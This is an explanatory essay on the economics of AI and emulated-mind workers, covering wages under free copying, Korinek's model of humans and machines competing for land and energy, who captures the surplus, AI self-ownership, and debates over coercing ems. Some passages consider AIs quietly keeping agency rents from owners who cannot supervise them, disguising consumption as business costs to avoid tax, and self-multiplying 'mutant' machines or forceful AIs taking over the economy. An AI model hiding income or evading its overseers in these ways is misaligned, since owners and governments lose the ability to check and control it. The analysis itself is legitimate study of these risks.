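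Caplan asked why employers would not threaten ems with pain or death. Hanson answered that threats seem to help only with routine physical work, and that they do not motivate the most productive people today. Caplan replied that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not free to quit and built the bomb quickly in fear of execution. He thought threats would work even better on ems, because employers would know from other copies how much each one could produce.

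Alexander worried less about cruelty than about competition removing ems' desires. In passages that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander expected employers to use drugs and adjustments to the mind until ems wanted only to do the task in front of them, with no interest in sex or leisure. He saw almost no difference between such ems and machines, and was not sure what it would mean for them to be conscious.

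Hanson thought that such workers would be less productive, because breaks improve work, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who do only the immediate task often lose out to those who also build relationships. He pointed out that Alexander worked long hours and was the sort of person an em economy would copy.

Hanson's reply is persuasive for the early em era, when engineers can adjust a mind only slightly and must keep the rest of it human. But breaks and friendships may help only because human brains need them. If engineers learn to redesign minds, today's best workers will no longer be good evidence of which traits are profitable. Hanson himself said he could offer no long-term assurances.

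### Bostrom's world of many AIs

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a similar economy in what he called a multipolar scenario, where no single AI or group takes over the world. The reading guide *Superintelligence 17* lists his conditions as the quick arrival of cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong protection of property. As in Hanson's models, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes.

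Bostrom compared workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors replaced them, and owners sold many to meatpackers. In a passage that Afflictor reprints, he notes that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, humans own capital. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) summarises his conclusion that if they keep it, their income from it will grow enormously with the economy.

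Bostrom also considered what happens once population catches up if a government gives every new person or digital mind an equal grant from a common pool. The lineages that reproduce fastest collect the most grants, and each grant shrinks until it barely supports its recipient. The guide describes his alternative, which is to make parents provide for their offspring out of their own resources, so that a lineage that copied itself recklessly would impoverish only itself.

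Population growth could also make humans poor. A population that doubles every 25 years grows a thousandfold in 250 years, so once the economy stops growing, even a thousandfold gain in wealth per person can disappear. Bostrom imagined that most humans might become "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the medicine and entertainment around them. The reading guide *Superintelligence 18* considers this unlikely as long as humans own some capital, lose little of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and do not have too many children. Hanson's humans do not face this problem because his scenario lasts only a year or two, too short for the human population to grow much.

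### If the workers are designed AIs

Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level AI because AI was progressing slowly. Veteran researchers had told him that their fields had moved 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in twenty years, which implied that the rest would take two to four centuries. His forecast now looks badly wrong. Software agents already do research and engineering at Anthropic, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

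The argument about wages still applies, and a designed AI might be even cheaper to keep than an em because it doesn't need sleep, leisure or retirement. It could save the two thirds of hardware costs that Hanson's ems save by ending their copies.

Hanson based his predictions about clans, friendship, love and religion on analogy with people, so most of them would lose their basis if ems were not humanlike. Caplan thought they had little basis anyway. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he argued that ems would differ only modestly from other AIs because employers would copy the most robot-like humans. He checked passages from five pages of the book and judged 80 percent of their claims wrong. Using the same evidence, Hanson counted 63 percent as disputed by Caplan and traced half of those disagreements to the question of how humanlike ems would be.

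It would also be harder to tell whether the workers' lives were good. Hanson could reason that an em feels roughly what a person would feel in its place. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that many moral intuitions depend on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. Bostrom also considered a future in which the workers are not conscious and an advanced civilisation has nobody left to enjoy it.

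Humans might own even more at the beginning if the AIs were designed rather than scanned from people, because a scanned person might bring savings into the em economy, while a designed AI starts with nothing unless someone gives it property. But Hanson expected ems to feel gratitude towards humans and to keep social ties with them. Designed AIs would have no human past to remember, and how they treated human owners would depend on how their makers had trained them.

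## Machines and humans competing for fixed land and energy

Hanson's ems leave most of the Earth to humans, but Korinek studied what happens if machines multiply until they need the same land and energy as people. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), a set of conference slides, he treats humans and machines as two populations sharing one fixed resource and works out how many of each it can support.

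### Two populations described in the same way

Korinek describes humans and machines in the same terms, whereas economists usually treat people as agents who consume and work, and machines as objects that people invest in. In his account, each population supplies labour and uses resources to maintain itself, improve or multiply. He told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business that food for humans and electricity for machines serve the same economic function.

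How fast a population grows depends on how much its members absorb:

next period's population = G(x) · this period's population

Here x is the amount each member absorbs, and G(x) is the factor by which the population grows, so a G(x) of 1.1 means growth of 10 percent. The subsistence cost, s, is the value of x at which G(x) is 1 and the population just replaces itself. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, suggests a simple version for poor human societies. The population grows at its natural rate as long as income covers subsistence, and any shortfall reduces it in proportion. With a natural rate of 2 percent and an income that covers 90 percent of subsistence, the population would shrink by about 8 percent.

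Output comes from

Y = T^α · (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is a fixed factor such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T as rent. As in Hanson's growth model, a machine can do any job that a person can. With no machines and α at ½, the formula matches the earlier valley example, where the harvest grew with the square root of the number of workers.

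Both populations hold steady when output exactly covers what they need:

s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y

### The frontier

Many combinations of humans and machines satisfy this equation. Korinek called the efficient ones, where one population could grow only if the other shrank, the Malthusian frontier. Later that year, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) renamed it the absorption frontier.

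An economy's position on the frontier depends on who owns T. At one end, humans own all of T and receive their own wages and all the rent, while machines receive only their marginal product, which just covers their upkeep. This holds whether humans also own the machines or the machines are free but landless ("emancipated but broke", in Korinek's phrase). At the other end, machines own all of T and collect the rent. In between, the two populations share T and its rent.

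Korinek's slides give the formulas but no numerical example, so the figures here are computed from his model. They assume that α is ½, a person's productivity and subsistence cost are both 1, and a machine produces 20 times as much as a person for the same upkeep (A_m/s_m = 20). One unit of human population is the number of people the land could support without machines.

| Who owns the land | Output | Rent | Wage as a share of human subsistence | Humans supported | Output absorbed by machines |
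|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, without machines | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Humans own all of it | 10 | 5 | 5% | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Humans own half | 15.1 | 7.5 | 3.3% | 3.9 | 11.2 |
| Humans own a tenth | 19.0 | 9.5 | 2.6% | 0.98 | 18.0 |
| Machines own all of it | 20 | 10 | 2.5% | 0 | 20 |

When humans own all the land, they gain by adding machines until one more would produce only its own upkeep. At that point the combined workforce does as much work as 100 units of humans, and output is 10, half of which is rent. A machine does a person's work for a twentieth of what the person needs to live, so the wage falls to 5 percent of subsistence. The rent of 5 plus these wages supports about 5.3 units of humans.

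Machines that own the land can use the rent to support machines that don't earn their own upkeep. The machines multiply until their upkeep takes the whole output of 20. A human could then earn only 2.5 percent of subsistence and would have no rent to live on, so no humans remain.

When people own only a tenth of the land, there are almost as many of them as lived on all of it before machines, because the machines on the other nine tenths have pushed up the rent. Korinek's steady states also assume that people multiply until their income just covers subsistence. If people instead had small families, kept their population at one unit and owned everything, each would live on about five times subsistence.

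### When machines are worth their upkeep

Machines do not always help the humans who own the land. Without machines, the last human worker in the example adds only half of what he needs to live, and rent makes up the rest. A machine has to do better than that and produce its full upkeep, or the owners lose by running it. Korinek's condition for machines to increase the number of humans the land can support is

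(1 − α) · A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

With α at ½, a machine must be more than twice as productive as a person with the same upkeep for human landowners to gain from running it. A machine only 1.5 times as productive would add output worth three quarters of its upkeep, so they should leave it switched off. A population of such machines could still live on the land if it owned it, and would produce 50% more than humans do there. Korinek describes machines below the threshold as competing with humans for resources, and calls the relationship above it symbiotic.

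If the fixed factor received 20 percent of output instead of half, the threshold would fall to 1.25. Output at the human end would be about 65,500 instead of 10, but the human wage would still be 5 percent of subsistence, because it depends only on what it costs a machine to do the same work. The example is therefore more informative about wages than about how rich landowners would become.

### An economy without people

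Output in the table is highest where no humans are left, so total output is a poor guide to how people are doing. A government that pursued only growth would move the economy towards a population made up entirely of machines.

Korinek argues that automation need not stop for lack of customers with wages to spend, and that the common belief otherwise is a fallacy. A power station run by machines could sell electricity to a chip factory, which sells chips to a mine, which sells metal to the power station. Each is both a customer and a supplier, and the machines' upkeep provides the demand.

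This shows that a machine-only economy is consistent, but not that it is likely. The machines would have to do every job needed to maintain themselves, including repairs. They would also need to control the land and energy. As long as humans own both, the same machines produce for humans.

### Korinek's long-run result

Korinek then lets machine productivity keep growing and returns to the general version of the model, with many goods and any production function. He concludes that the human wage and the number of humans both fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

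- humans stay at their end of the frontier, so that AIs have no property rights
- none of the fixed factors needed to produce what humans consume are valuable to AIs
- human labour is essential for producing something that is essential to AIs

The slides state the result without a proof.

#### Keeping the land

The first condition protects people as owners but not as workers. If machines in the example were 40 times as productive as humans, rather than 20, for the same upkeep, the wage would halve to 2.5 percent of subsistence and the rent would double to 10.

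The condition also looks stricter than necessary. People who kept a tenth of the land while machine productivity doubled in this way could support about 1.9 units of humans instead of one. Human numbers fall only if the human share of the land shrinks faster than machines improve. In the example, machine productivity would have to double each time the human share halved to keep the number of humans roughly constant.

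If owners can still farm their land by hand, a tenth of the land can feed a tenth of the original population, whatever the machines do elsewhere. A secure share would protect people from the extinction that Korinek predicts, unless the machine economy damaged their land, for example by heating the climate.

The result depends mostly on whether humans keep their land, which the production formula does not determine. Korinek lists several ways machines could gain resources within an ordinary market. They might start with some property, produce more than humans, or be more patient and save more. Intelligent machines might also manage property that humans still legally own, keeping part of the income because nobody could check their work closely. Economists call such gains agency rents.

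Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, expect humans to be tempted to sell their land, because a superintelligent AI may earn more from it than any human could and so offer more for it. Even a family that sold only 2 percent of its remaining land each year would have about 13 percent left after a century, and rents would have to rise more than sevenfold to keep its rental income the same.

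#### Needing different resources

Korinek and Stiglitz think AIs could at first multiply without making human life much more expensive, because the scarce materials they need, such as silicon, are mostly of little interest to humans. During this stage, humanity as a whole gains from trading with them. Later the AIs become so numerous that they compete with humans for land and energy.

Energy is the hardest resource to keep separate for humans and machines. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues that very advanced technology could overcome most other shortages by using energy, for instance to recover minerals scattered through the environment, leaving energy as the main scarcity. He also points to biofuels, which have contributed to recent famines because crops that could feed people can be made into fuel instead.

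Suppose a hectare of farmland rents for 1,000 dollars a year and feeds ten people, so the land accounts for 100 dollars of each person's annual food bill. If a data-centre operator offers 50,000 dollars a year for it, the ten people would have to pay 5,000 dollars each for the land alone to keep it in farming. Someone without land whose wage has fallen to 3,000 dollars a year can't afford that, even if computers and clothes have become almost free.

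The owner of the hectare is 49,000 dollars a year richer and could still choose to feed the same ten people. The rent that makes food unaffordable for people without land is the landowner's income. Tenants would face the same problem with housing, since flats need land. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), Korinek concludes that factors of production nobody can reproduce eventually earn the entire surplus from labour-replacing technology.

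But higher rents also make it more expensive to keep land for human use. An owner who keeps land as a farm, a garden or a nature reserve gives up 50,000 dollars a year in rent instead of 1,000. If the government taxes land according to its market value, an owner without other income may have to sell some of the land to pay the tax.

Pueyo uses rising prices to question a common reassurance, which he attributes to Bostrom, that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. If the growth were mostly in online services while food remained scarce, a tiny share might buy very little food. This is a serious problem for people who live on a fixed pension or whose savings don't keep up with rents, but much less of one for people who own land or energy, because their income rises with the price of what they own.

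#### Being needed by machines

AIs still need people to build and run data centres and to supervise agents. As long as AIs can't maintain themselves without human work, a larger AI population increases demand for that work.

Only work that is essential to AIs meets the condition. People may always prefer a human priest or therapist, but the customers would be other people, who would need their own source of income. If AIs needed only a few thousand specialists, those specialists could earn fortunes while everyone else earned next to nothing.

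Necessary skills may also become unnecessary. Korinek and Stiglitz expected programmers to gain a great deal from the early growth of AI, since AIs need programming to improve. AI agents now do programming work too.

Pueyo gives a different reason why human work might survive. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while today's machines depend on minerals that are getting scarcer. People might therefore remain cheaper than machines for work that requires neither great strength nor great intelligence. In Korinek's terms, the ratio A_m/s_m would stop rising before machines could undercut people in every job. Even so, Pueyo expects wages in such an economy to fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work.

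### How soon energy could run short

The model does not predict when land and energy will become a problem. That happens only when machines use enough of them to affect prices. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that humans consume only about 0.1 percent of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, which leaves room for a thousandfold increase. At 3 percent growth a year, that increase would take about 230 years.

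Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) suggest in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3 to 15 percent a year. At 15 percent, demand would grow a thousandfold in about 50 years. Even if humans now use only a tenth of what Korinek and Stiglitz estimated, demand would reach the limit only about 16 years later, so large reserves provide less protection than they seem to.

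These are not forecasts. Electricity is only part of the world's energy use, and nobody knows whether demand could grow by 15 percent a year for half a century. Prices would rise long before solar panels covered every sunny field, and the higher prices would slow the growth but also harm people without property sooner. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, which has a commercial interest in the idea that growth will eventually require energy from space.

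Heat could limit energy use even if energy were plentiful. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Pueyo notes that this would eventually warm the planet even if the energy came from nuclear fusion or from solar power collected in space and sent to Earth. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) uses the term "capacity margin" for the gap between the energy the Earth can safely dissipate and the amount it dissipates now.

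Running AI uses energy, which narrows this margin, but AI can also save energy by making production more efficient. The savings could be larger at first, widening the margin. Later, if AIs expand production far beyond today's level, the heat from that production could use up the margin. A fixed T is therefore a reasonable assumption for an economy confined to the Earth, though the limit might be a long way off.

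### Looking for the race in today's economy

Korinek thought the competition might already have begun. He pointed to the rising prices of things that AIs need, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley, and to labour's falling share of income. In the American national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, he counted household consumption, 68 percent of domestic spending, as absorption by humans, and investment, 18 percent, as absorption by machines. He thought the investment figure greatly understated what machines absorb, because firms record most of the relevant spending as a running cost.

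The figures fit his theory, but they also fit an ordinary technology boom. At the human end of the frontier, nearly half of output goes to machine upkeep, and humans still receive all the surplus. Heavy investment in computing therefore doesn't show who will benefit from it unless we also know who controls the income left after the machines' costs are covered.

Korinek suggested that large technology companies could be an early form of artificially intelligent agent, since they accumulate wealth and their shareholders have only limited control. The comparison is useful as a warning about control, but unlike a machine that owns itself, a company has shareholders who can sell their shares and receive dividends, and what the company owns is part of their wealth.

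### What the model leaves out

Korinek's formula has no government, and so no voting, taxes or limits on who may own land. It also has no armies or thieves. In his slides, he did mention force as one way machines could gain resources outside the market, and gave computer viruses as an example. A virus takes computing power without buying it, and doesn't need to be conscious to do so.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models the taking of property by force, which Korinek leaves out. In its "jungle economy", anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and always benefits from having more, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything. If it benefits only up to some limit, humans keep what is left over. The price of land plays no role, because a landowner who can't keep others off his land can't collect rent.

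The formula compares steady states and does not describe how an economy moves between them. Korinek and Stiglitz describe the path in words. People without useful skills lose income first, while humanity as a whole still benefits from cheap production. Later, scarce resources become too expensive for ordinary people. The population could then decline without anyone starving, because couples may decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children. This could look much like the falling birth rates in rich countries today, and voters might not recognise it as a Malthusian crisis.

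The model also simplifies by treating the supplies of land and energy as fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might overcome one shortage after another, just as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels, and that energy from beyond the Earth could enlarge the supply. The formula is too optimistic, however, in letting extra labour make up for scarce land or energy without limit. The output of 65,500 in the variant with a smaller land share came from the same land as the output of 10. Real machines need some minimum amount of electricity, which extra machines can't replace.

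The model is now available mainly in slides from talks in 2018 and 2019. Korinek and Stiglitz cite a 2017 working paper with the same title as the first set, but their own account has no frontier and no equations for the race between humans and machines. Korinek and Lockwood's later *Public Finance in the Age of AI* considers a stage at which autonomous AGI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources. It treats taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch when the remaining fish will breed.

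## Owned and self-owning AI workers, and who receives the surplus

Korinek's frontier depends on who owns the land, but the machines that work on it also need an owner. Companies own them today. A society could instead let AIs own themselves, as Hanson's uploaded lawyer does, and keep what they earn. As long as anyone can make more copies, this choice has little effect on who gets the income from AI labour.

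The surplus is the output left over after every worker's upkeep. In the valley, 2,500 copies harvest 5,000 sacks and need 2,500 of those sacks to keep running. The other 2,500 sacks are the surplus, and the landowners receive all of it as rent.

### Where a copy's wage goes

Suppose a copy costs 1,000 dollars a year to run. Electricity, cooling and space take 800 dollars, and the other 200 pays off its hardware, with interest, over the hardware's lifetime. With free copying, the wage settles at 1,000 dollars.

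If a firm owns the copy, the firm collects the wage, pays the 800 dollars and keeps 200, which is just enough to recover the price of the hardware and the interest the money would have earned elsewhere. If the copy owns itself but borrowed the price of its hardware, it pays the same 800 dollars and sends 200 to its lender. A copy without debts, perhaps because somebody gave it its hardware, can keep the 200 dollars, but if it spends the money on something else, it can't replace its hardware when that wears out.

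Hanson's 2001 growth model treats owned and indebted machines alike, because whoever pays for a new machine must recover the money from its wages, as its owner or as its creditor, and the wage is the same either way. Korinek's "emancipated but broke" machines are in this position. The surplus goes to the owners of resources that the machines need but investors can't multiply. In the long run these are land and energy, and for a time they could include chips, if few factories can make them.

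### Sellers who hold copies back

The result changes if the number of copies stays below the level that free copying would produce. Suppose a single clan does all the work in the valley and decides how many members to have. With 2,500 copies, each earns only its upkeep of 1 sack. With 625 copies, the harvest falls to 2,500 sacks and the landowners lose half their rent, but the wage rises to 2 sacks, so each copy has 1 to spare. No other number of copies gives the clan a larger total surplus.

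More clans would weaken this. The figures below assume that all clans are equally productive and that each chooses its own size, taking the others' sizes as given.

| Competing clans | Copies | Wage (sacks) | Rent to landowners | Left to the clans after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 2 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 2 | 1,406 | 1.33 | 1,875 | 469 |
| 5 | 2,025 | 1.11 | 2,250 | 225 |
| Very many | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0 |

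Five competing clans are enough to bring the wage to within about 11 percent of upkeep. Hanson expects around 1,000 clans to earn most wages in the em economy, but only a few might be good at any one job. His wage formula in an io9 interview on Gizmodo therefore includes any extra amount needed to get two productive ems to compete.

Clans could also agree to limit their numbers. In Overcoming Bias' *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson doubts that close cooperation within clans would transform the economy, because people already have good ways to cooperate, such as talking and reputation, and often give them up to gain flexibility and specialisation. Each member would also be tempted to cheat. In the valley with one clan, anyone who secretly paid 1 sack to run an extra copy could collect almost 2 sacks from its work.

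Software may resist this temptation better than people do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, and cites evidence from German petrol stations, which began using such algorithms in 2017. But newcomers can copy AI workers more cheaply and quickly than they can build petrol stations, so clans would have to keep out newcomers as well as trust each other.

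A company with exclusive rights to the best model has an easier task. It could license the model to anyone in the valley for 1 sack per copy per year. Operators would then have to earn 2 sacks from each copy, so they would stop at 625 copies, and the company would collect 625 sacks. This money would go to the company's shareholders, whereas a self-owning clan would have shared it among its members. Competition from the next best model limits the fee. If a rival's model could do the same work for 1.2 sacks, the company could charge only 0.2 per copy and would earn about 350 sacks.

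Who owns the AI workers therefore matters most when someone can restrict copying.

### AIs that are hard to supervise

An AI's legal owner may not receive everything the AI earns, since the AI may collect agency rents. Suppose each copy in the valley can hold back a tenth of a sack a year, and stopping it would cost its owner more than that. Owners would count the loss as part of the cost of running a copy and stop adding copies at about 2,070. The AIs would then keep about 207 sacks beyond what they need, while rent would be about 2,270 sacks, so they would control roughly 8 percent of the surplus without legally owning anything.

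Korinek saw rising savings at information technology companies as a possible sign of such rents, although companies also save for ordinary reasons. If supervision gets cheaper, the rents should shrink. AIs might do the supervising, but this helps only if they don't side with the AIs they check.

In a more extreme model by the economists Ely and Szentes, summarised by Hadfield and Koh, AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers can't perfectly tell them apart from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, the whole economy consists of AI making AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This happens even if the machines have no property rights. However, the model describes where the economy ends up, and owners might notice well before then that their machines were making fewer goods.

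AIs could also start out with property. If one of the valley's 25 fields belonged to an AI, its rent of 100 sacks a year could support 100 copies that did no paid work. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers one way this could happen, in which agents keep running after the person they worked for has died. An AI with spare income could also save, so even a small holding might grow.

### Whether humans stay rich because AIs are poor

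"Gradual disempowerment" is the idea that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government step by step as AI takes over their roles, without any AI setting out to seize power. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, disputed the economic part of this idea in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that if AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If AIs do earn wages, copying may push those wages down to subsistence, so that human income from assets is far larger than AI wages. If AI wages stay high, governments can tax more than half of them and give the money to humans. He expected only a small fraction of people to own much of the capital.

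David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who defended the idea of gradual disempowerment, asked why it should matter whether AI wages were at subsistence. By the same reasoning, he wrote, monkeys would have nothing to fear from a human-run economy, because humans would multiply until they were poor. Davidson answered that AIs who spend their whole wage on computing power can't save money or influence what the economy produces. If humans have all the spendable income, firms make chips only to the extent that chips help them provide what humans want. But no part of the human economy exists to provide things for monkeys.

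Duvenaud objected that competition also pushes companies' revenue towards their costs, yet some earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that AI wages would not be exactly at the limit but thought they might be "pretty close". In his last reply, Davidson called the limit a reason not to expect humans to keep more money than AI, apparently the opposite of what he meant, and Duvenaud answered that he had been arguing for the same thing.

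Davidson is right that a landowner's rent rises as poor workers multiply, while a monkey has no rent to collect. But his argument assumes that human property rights hold. Monkeys lose their forest to poor farmers as well as rich ones because no one enforces a monkey's right to it.

Duvenaud also doubted that governments could easily tax AI income, since an AI can make its consumption hard to distinguish from business spending. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 dollars of hardware for its job but buys 1,500 dollars' worth and reports all of it as a cost. It appears to live at subsistence and has no profit to tax, yet it has spent 500 dollars on what it wanted. Davidson acknowledged that this could shift the economy towards what AIs prefer, even if they received no wages. Competition would limit such spending, because an AI that spent less could charge less for the same job. Where competition is weak,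 though, an AI that reports little profit may still be well off.

Even if the surplus stays with humans, most of them may receive little of it. Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good AI advisers.

### The case for letting AIs keep their wages

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that sufficiently capable AIs should be free to work for themselves and hold property. He distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment of humans. In the peaceful kind, humans' share of wealth and power shrinks, but nobody robs or kills them, and they may be much richer than before.

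*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans in an AI economy to a landowning aristocracy. Aristocrats dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position within one or two centuries. The essay argues that humans probably would not remain rentiers by default in a competitive AI economy. Barnett uses the same analogy but points out that many individual aristocrats still prospered, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

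His moral argument is that an AI with a mind capable of adult responsibility should have adult freedoms, whatever it is made of. Most people would be horrified if parents used genetic engineering to create children who wanted only to serve them, even if the law protected the children from abuse. His practical argument is that AIs with a legal way to pursue their own goals have less reason to use force. But he accepts that societies should extend freedoms slowly, since they have long experience raising children and no comparable experience with AIs.

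One reader asked where free AIs would get their money. A few people might give some to AIs they had created, but probably not a large fraction of the world's wealth. A government that paid every AI a minimum income would have to control how many there were, or somebody could bankrupt it by making more. AIs that worked for a living would earn subsistence wages. The reader added that other classes gained on the aristocrats by earning wages, but AIs might not be able to catch up this way.

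Barnett replied that emancipated slaves also started with very little and still gained some autonomy through paid work. He saw nothing inherently wrong with subsistence wages and expected AIs to earn more until they saturated the labour market. He gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, selling its own services for 20 dollars a month, which he thought would cover its hosting and perhaps leave something over. The example works only if something stops other copies of GPT-4o from undercutting that price.

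Under free copying, autonomy would probably not make AIs rich, but for the same reason granting it would cost owners little. An owned copy brings its owner only an ordinary return, and the owner could earn the same return by lending to a self-owning copy, provided that the copy repays. The AI would gain the right to choose or refuse work. Granting self-ownership would cost owners much more in the valley where one company holds the rights to the model, because the 625 sacks of licence fees would go to the clan instead. We should expect the strongest opposition from companies in that position.

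### Whether forced labour would pay

An em that could not refuse work would be a slave with a human mind, and economists disagree about how many ems would live this way. Owning a worker is valuable because the owner keeps the difference between the market wage and the cost of upkeep (lecture notes quoted on Econlib, 2012). This difference disappears at the Malthusian limit.

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* supports the point with Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. Gunpowder made the steppe safe to settle, so land became abundant and labour scarce. Free peasants could then have demanded high wages, so the ruling class tied them to the land to keep wages down. In crowded medieval Europe, where peasants' wages were low even without serfdom, the institution had withered by 1300.

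Hanson concluded that a minimum wage for ems, or a limit on their reproduction, might encourage slavery. If an em costs 10 dollars a year to run and earns 100, someone who secretly copies it and forces the copy to work gains 90 dollars a year. Enforcement would mean inspecting every object that could contain a computer. If wages are close to 10 dollars, the crime brings little profit.

But coercion could also raise profits by getting more work out of the same hardware. Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves" for this reason. He thinks most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and the humans who first made ems would choose docile minds to copy. They could give a few dozen copies of a mind life-or-death incentives to see how much it can achieve, then threaten all its other copies with pain if they fell short.

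Human slave owners lacked this information. Caplan points out that an owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 percent of the slaves. Copies of one mind have about the same ability, so one quota would suit them all. He calls the outcome great because humans would be safe and fabulously rich, and he doubts that ems would be conscious.

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, published on Overcoming Bias, reviews the economics of slavery. Owners relied on close control and pain for work such as rowing galleys, digging in mines and picking cotton. In complex jobs, they usually let slaves decide the details and keep some of what they earned. Some owners collected only a fixed payment or a share of income, much as a lender does. Hanson expects most jobs done by ems (emulated human minds) to be complex, and he thinks an ordinary loan would give investors nearly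 everything that ownership could. He concedes that copying makes some forced labour more likely, since copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job where close control works best.

In a quick review, *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economist Bradley Hansen called some of Robin Hanson's statements wrong and others contestable. He discussed the claim that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent in the Roman Empire and the American South. The 1860 census counted about a third of the population of the American slave states as enslaved.

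A system can be profitable for owners but very wasteful overall. *One Giant Leap*, a study of American emancipation, counts the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people and estimates that ending it brought gains equivalent to a 4 to 35 percent rise in the country's productivity. The persistence of slavery therefore shows that owners may choose it, but is weak evidence that it was efficient.

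A reader of Hanson's review argued that if ems earn only 0.1 percent more than their upkeep, monitoring that costs 0.1 percent uses up the owner's entire gain. Even a slight preference among customers for free labour would then be enough to favour free ems. The reader added that the choice would depend on which system produced more. This could also support Caplan's view, because if threats raised output by even 1 percent, free ems could not compete.

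Hanson's argument shows that nobody would enslave ems to save on wages, but it does not rebut Caplan's claim about output. Both arguments rely on evidence from human workers, whose performance was much harder to measure than copies' performance would be. Even if Caplan is right, slave owners would not keep the gain for long, because they would compete by making more copies until the benefit went to their customers and to the owners of land and energy.

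### Agents with their own wallets

So far, self-owning AI workers exist only in an incomplete form. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that current agents have no legal identity of their own and can't hold assets or receive payments directly. Coinbase, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard have worked on giving agents access to money, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), but several of the resulting products only let agents buy things for consumers.

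Cryptocurrency offers a way around the legal problem, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it. An AI agent can hold the key and pay for computing. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns against calling such an agent autonomous, since whoever runs its servers can still shut it down.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition under which an agent could pay its own way:

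E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The agent's subsistence cost is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can meet this condition for long. They cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about 200 dollars in revenue, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also mention a system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or 168 dollars a week. An agent with those earnings and running costs would barely break even. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, even leading agents completed only about 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. Newer models may do much better, but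 Qu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive test that measured revenue and costs together.

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, comes closer to a working population. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes its agents as holding their own wallets, issuing cryptocurrency tokens to fund themselves and creating successor agents. Some lineages survived and others died out. Surviving on income from issuing tokens does not show that agents could support themselves by selling useful work, since people who buy a token may be betting that its price will rise.

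The people who deploy such agents usually do so to make money. They hold the owner keys, set the goal and take whatever the agent earns beyond its costs. Qu and colleagues describe other arrangements for agents that copy themselves. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep everything it earns. All copies could share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy could keep what it needs to operate and send part of any excess to the developer, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer a shared wallet or a tax at first, because both bring in money. An agent could then pay all its own bills while a human owner collects much of the surplus.

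## The argument that humans would be left in comfortable retirement

In Duvenaud's comparison, monkeys lose their forest because nobody enforces a monkey's right to it. Hanson argued that AIs would enforce humans' rights because they would need the same rules for themselves. He made this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, and applied it to ems in *The Age of Em*.

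### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in future. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Around the same time, a workshop of two dozen experts accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something.

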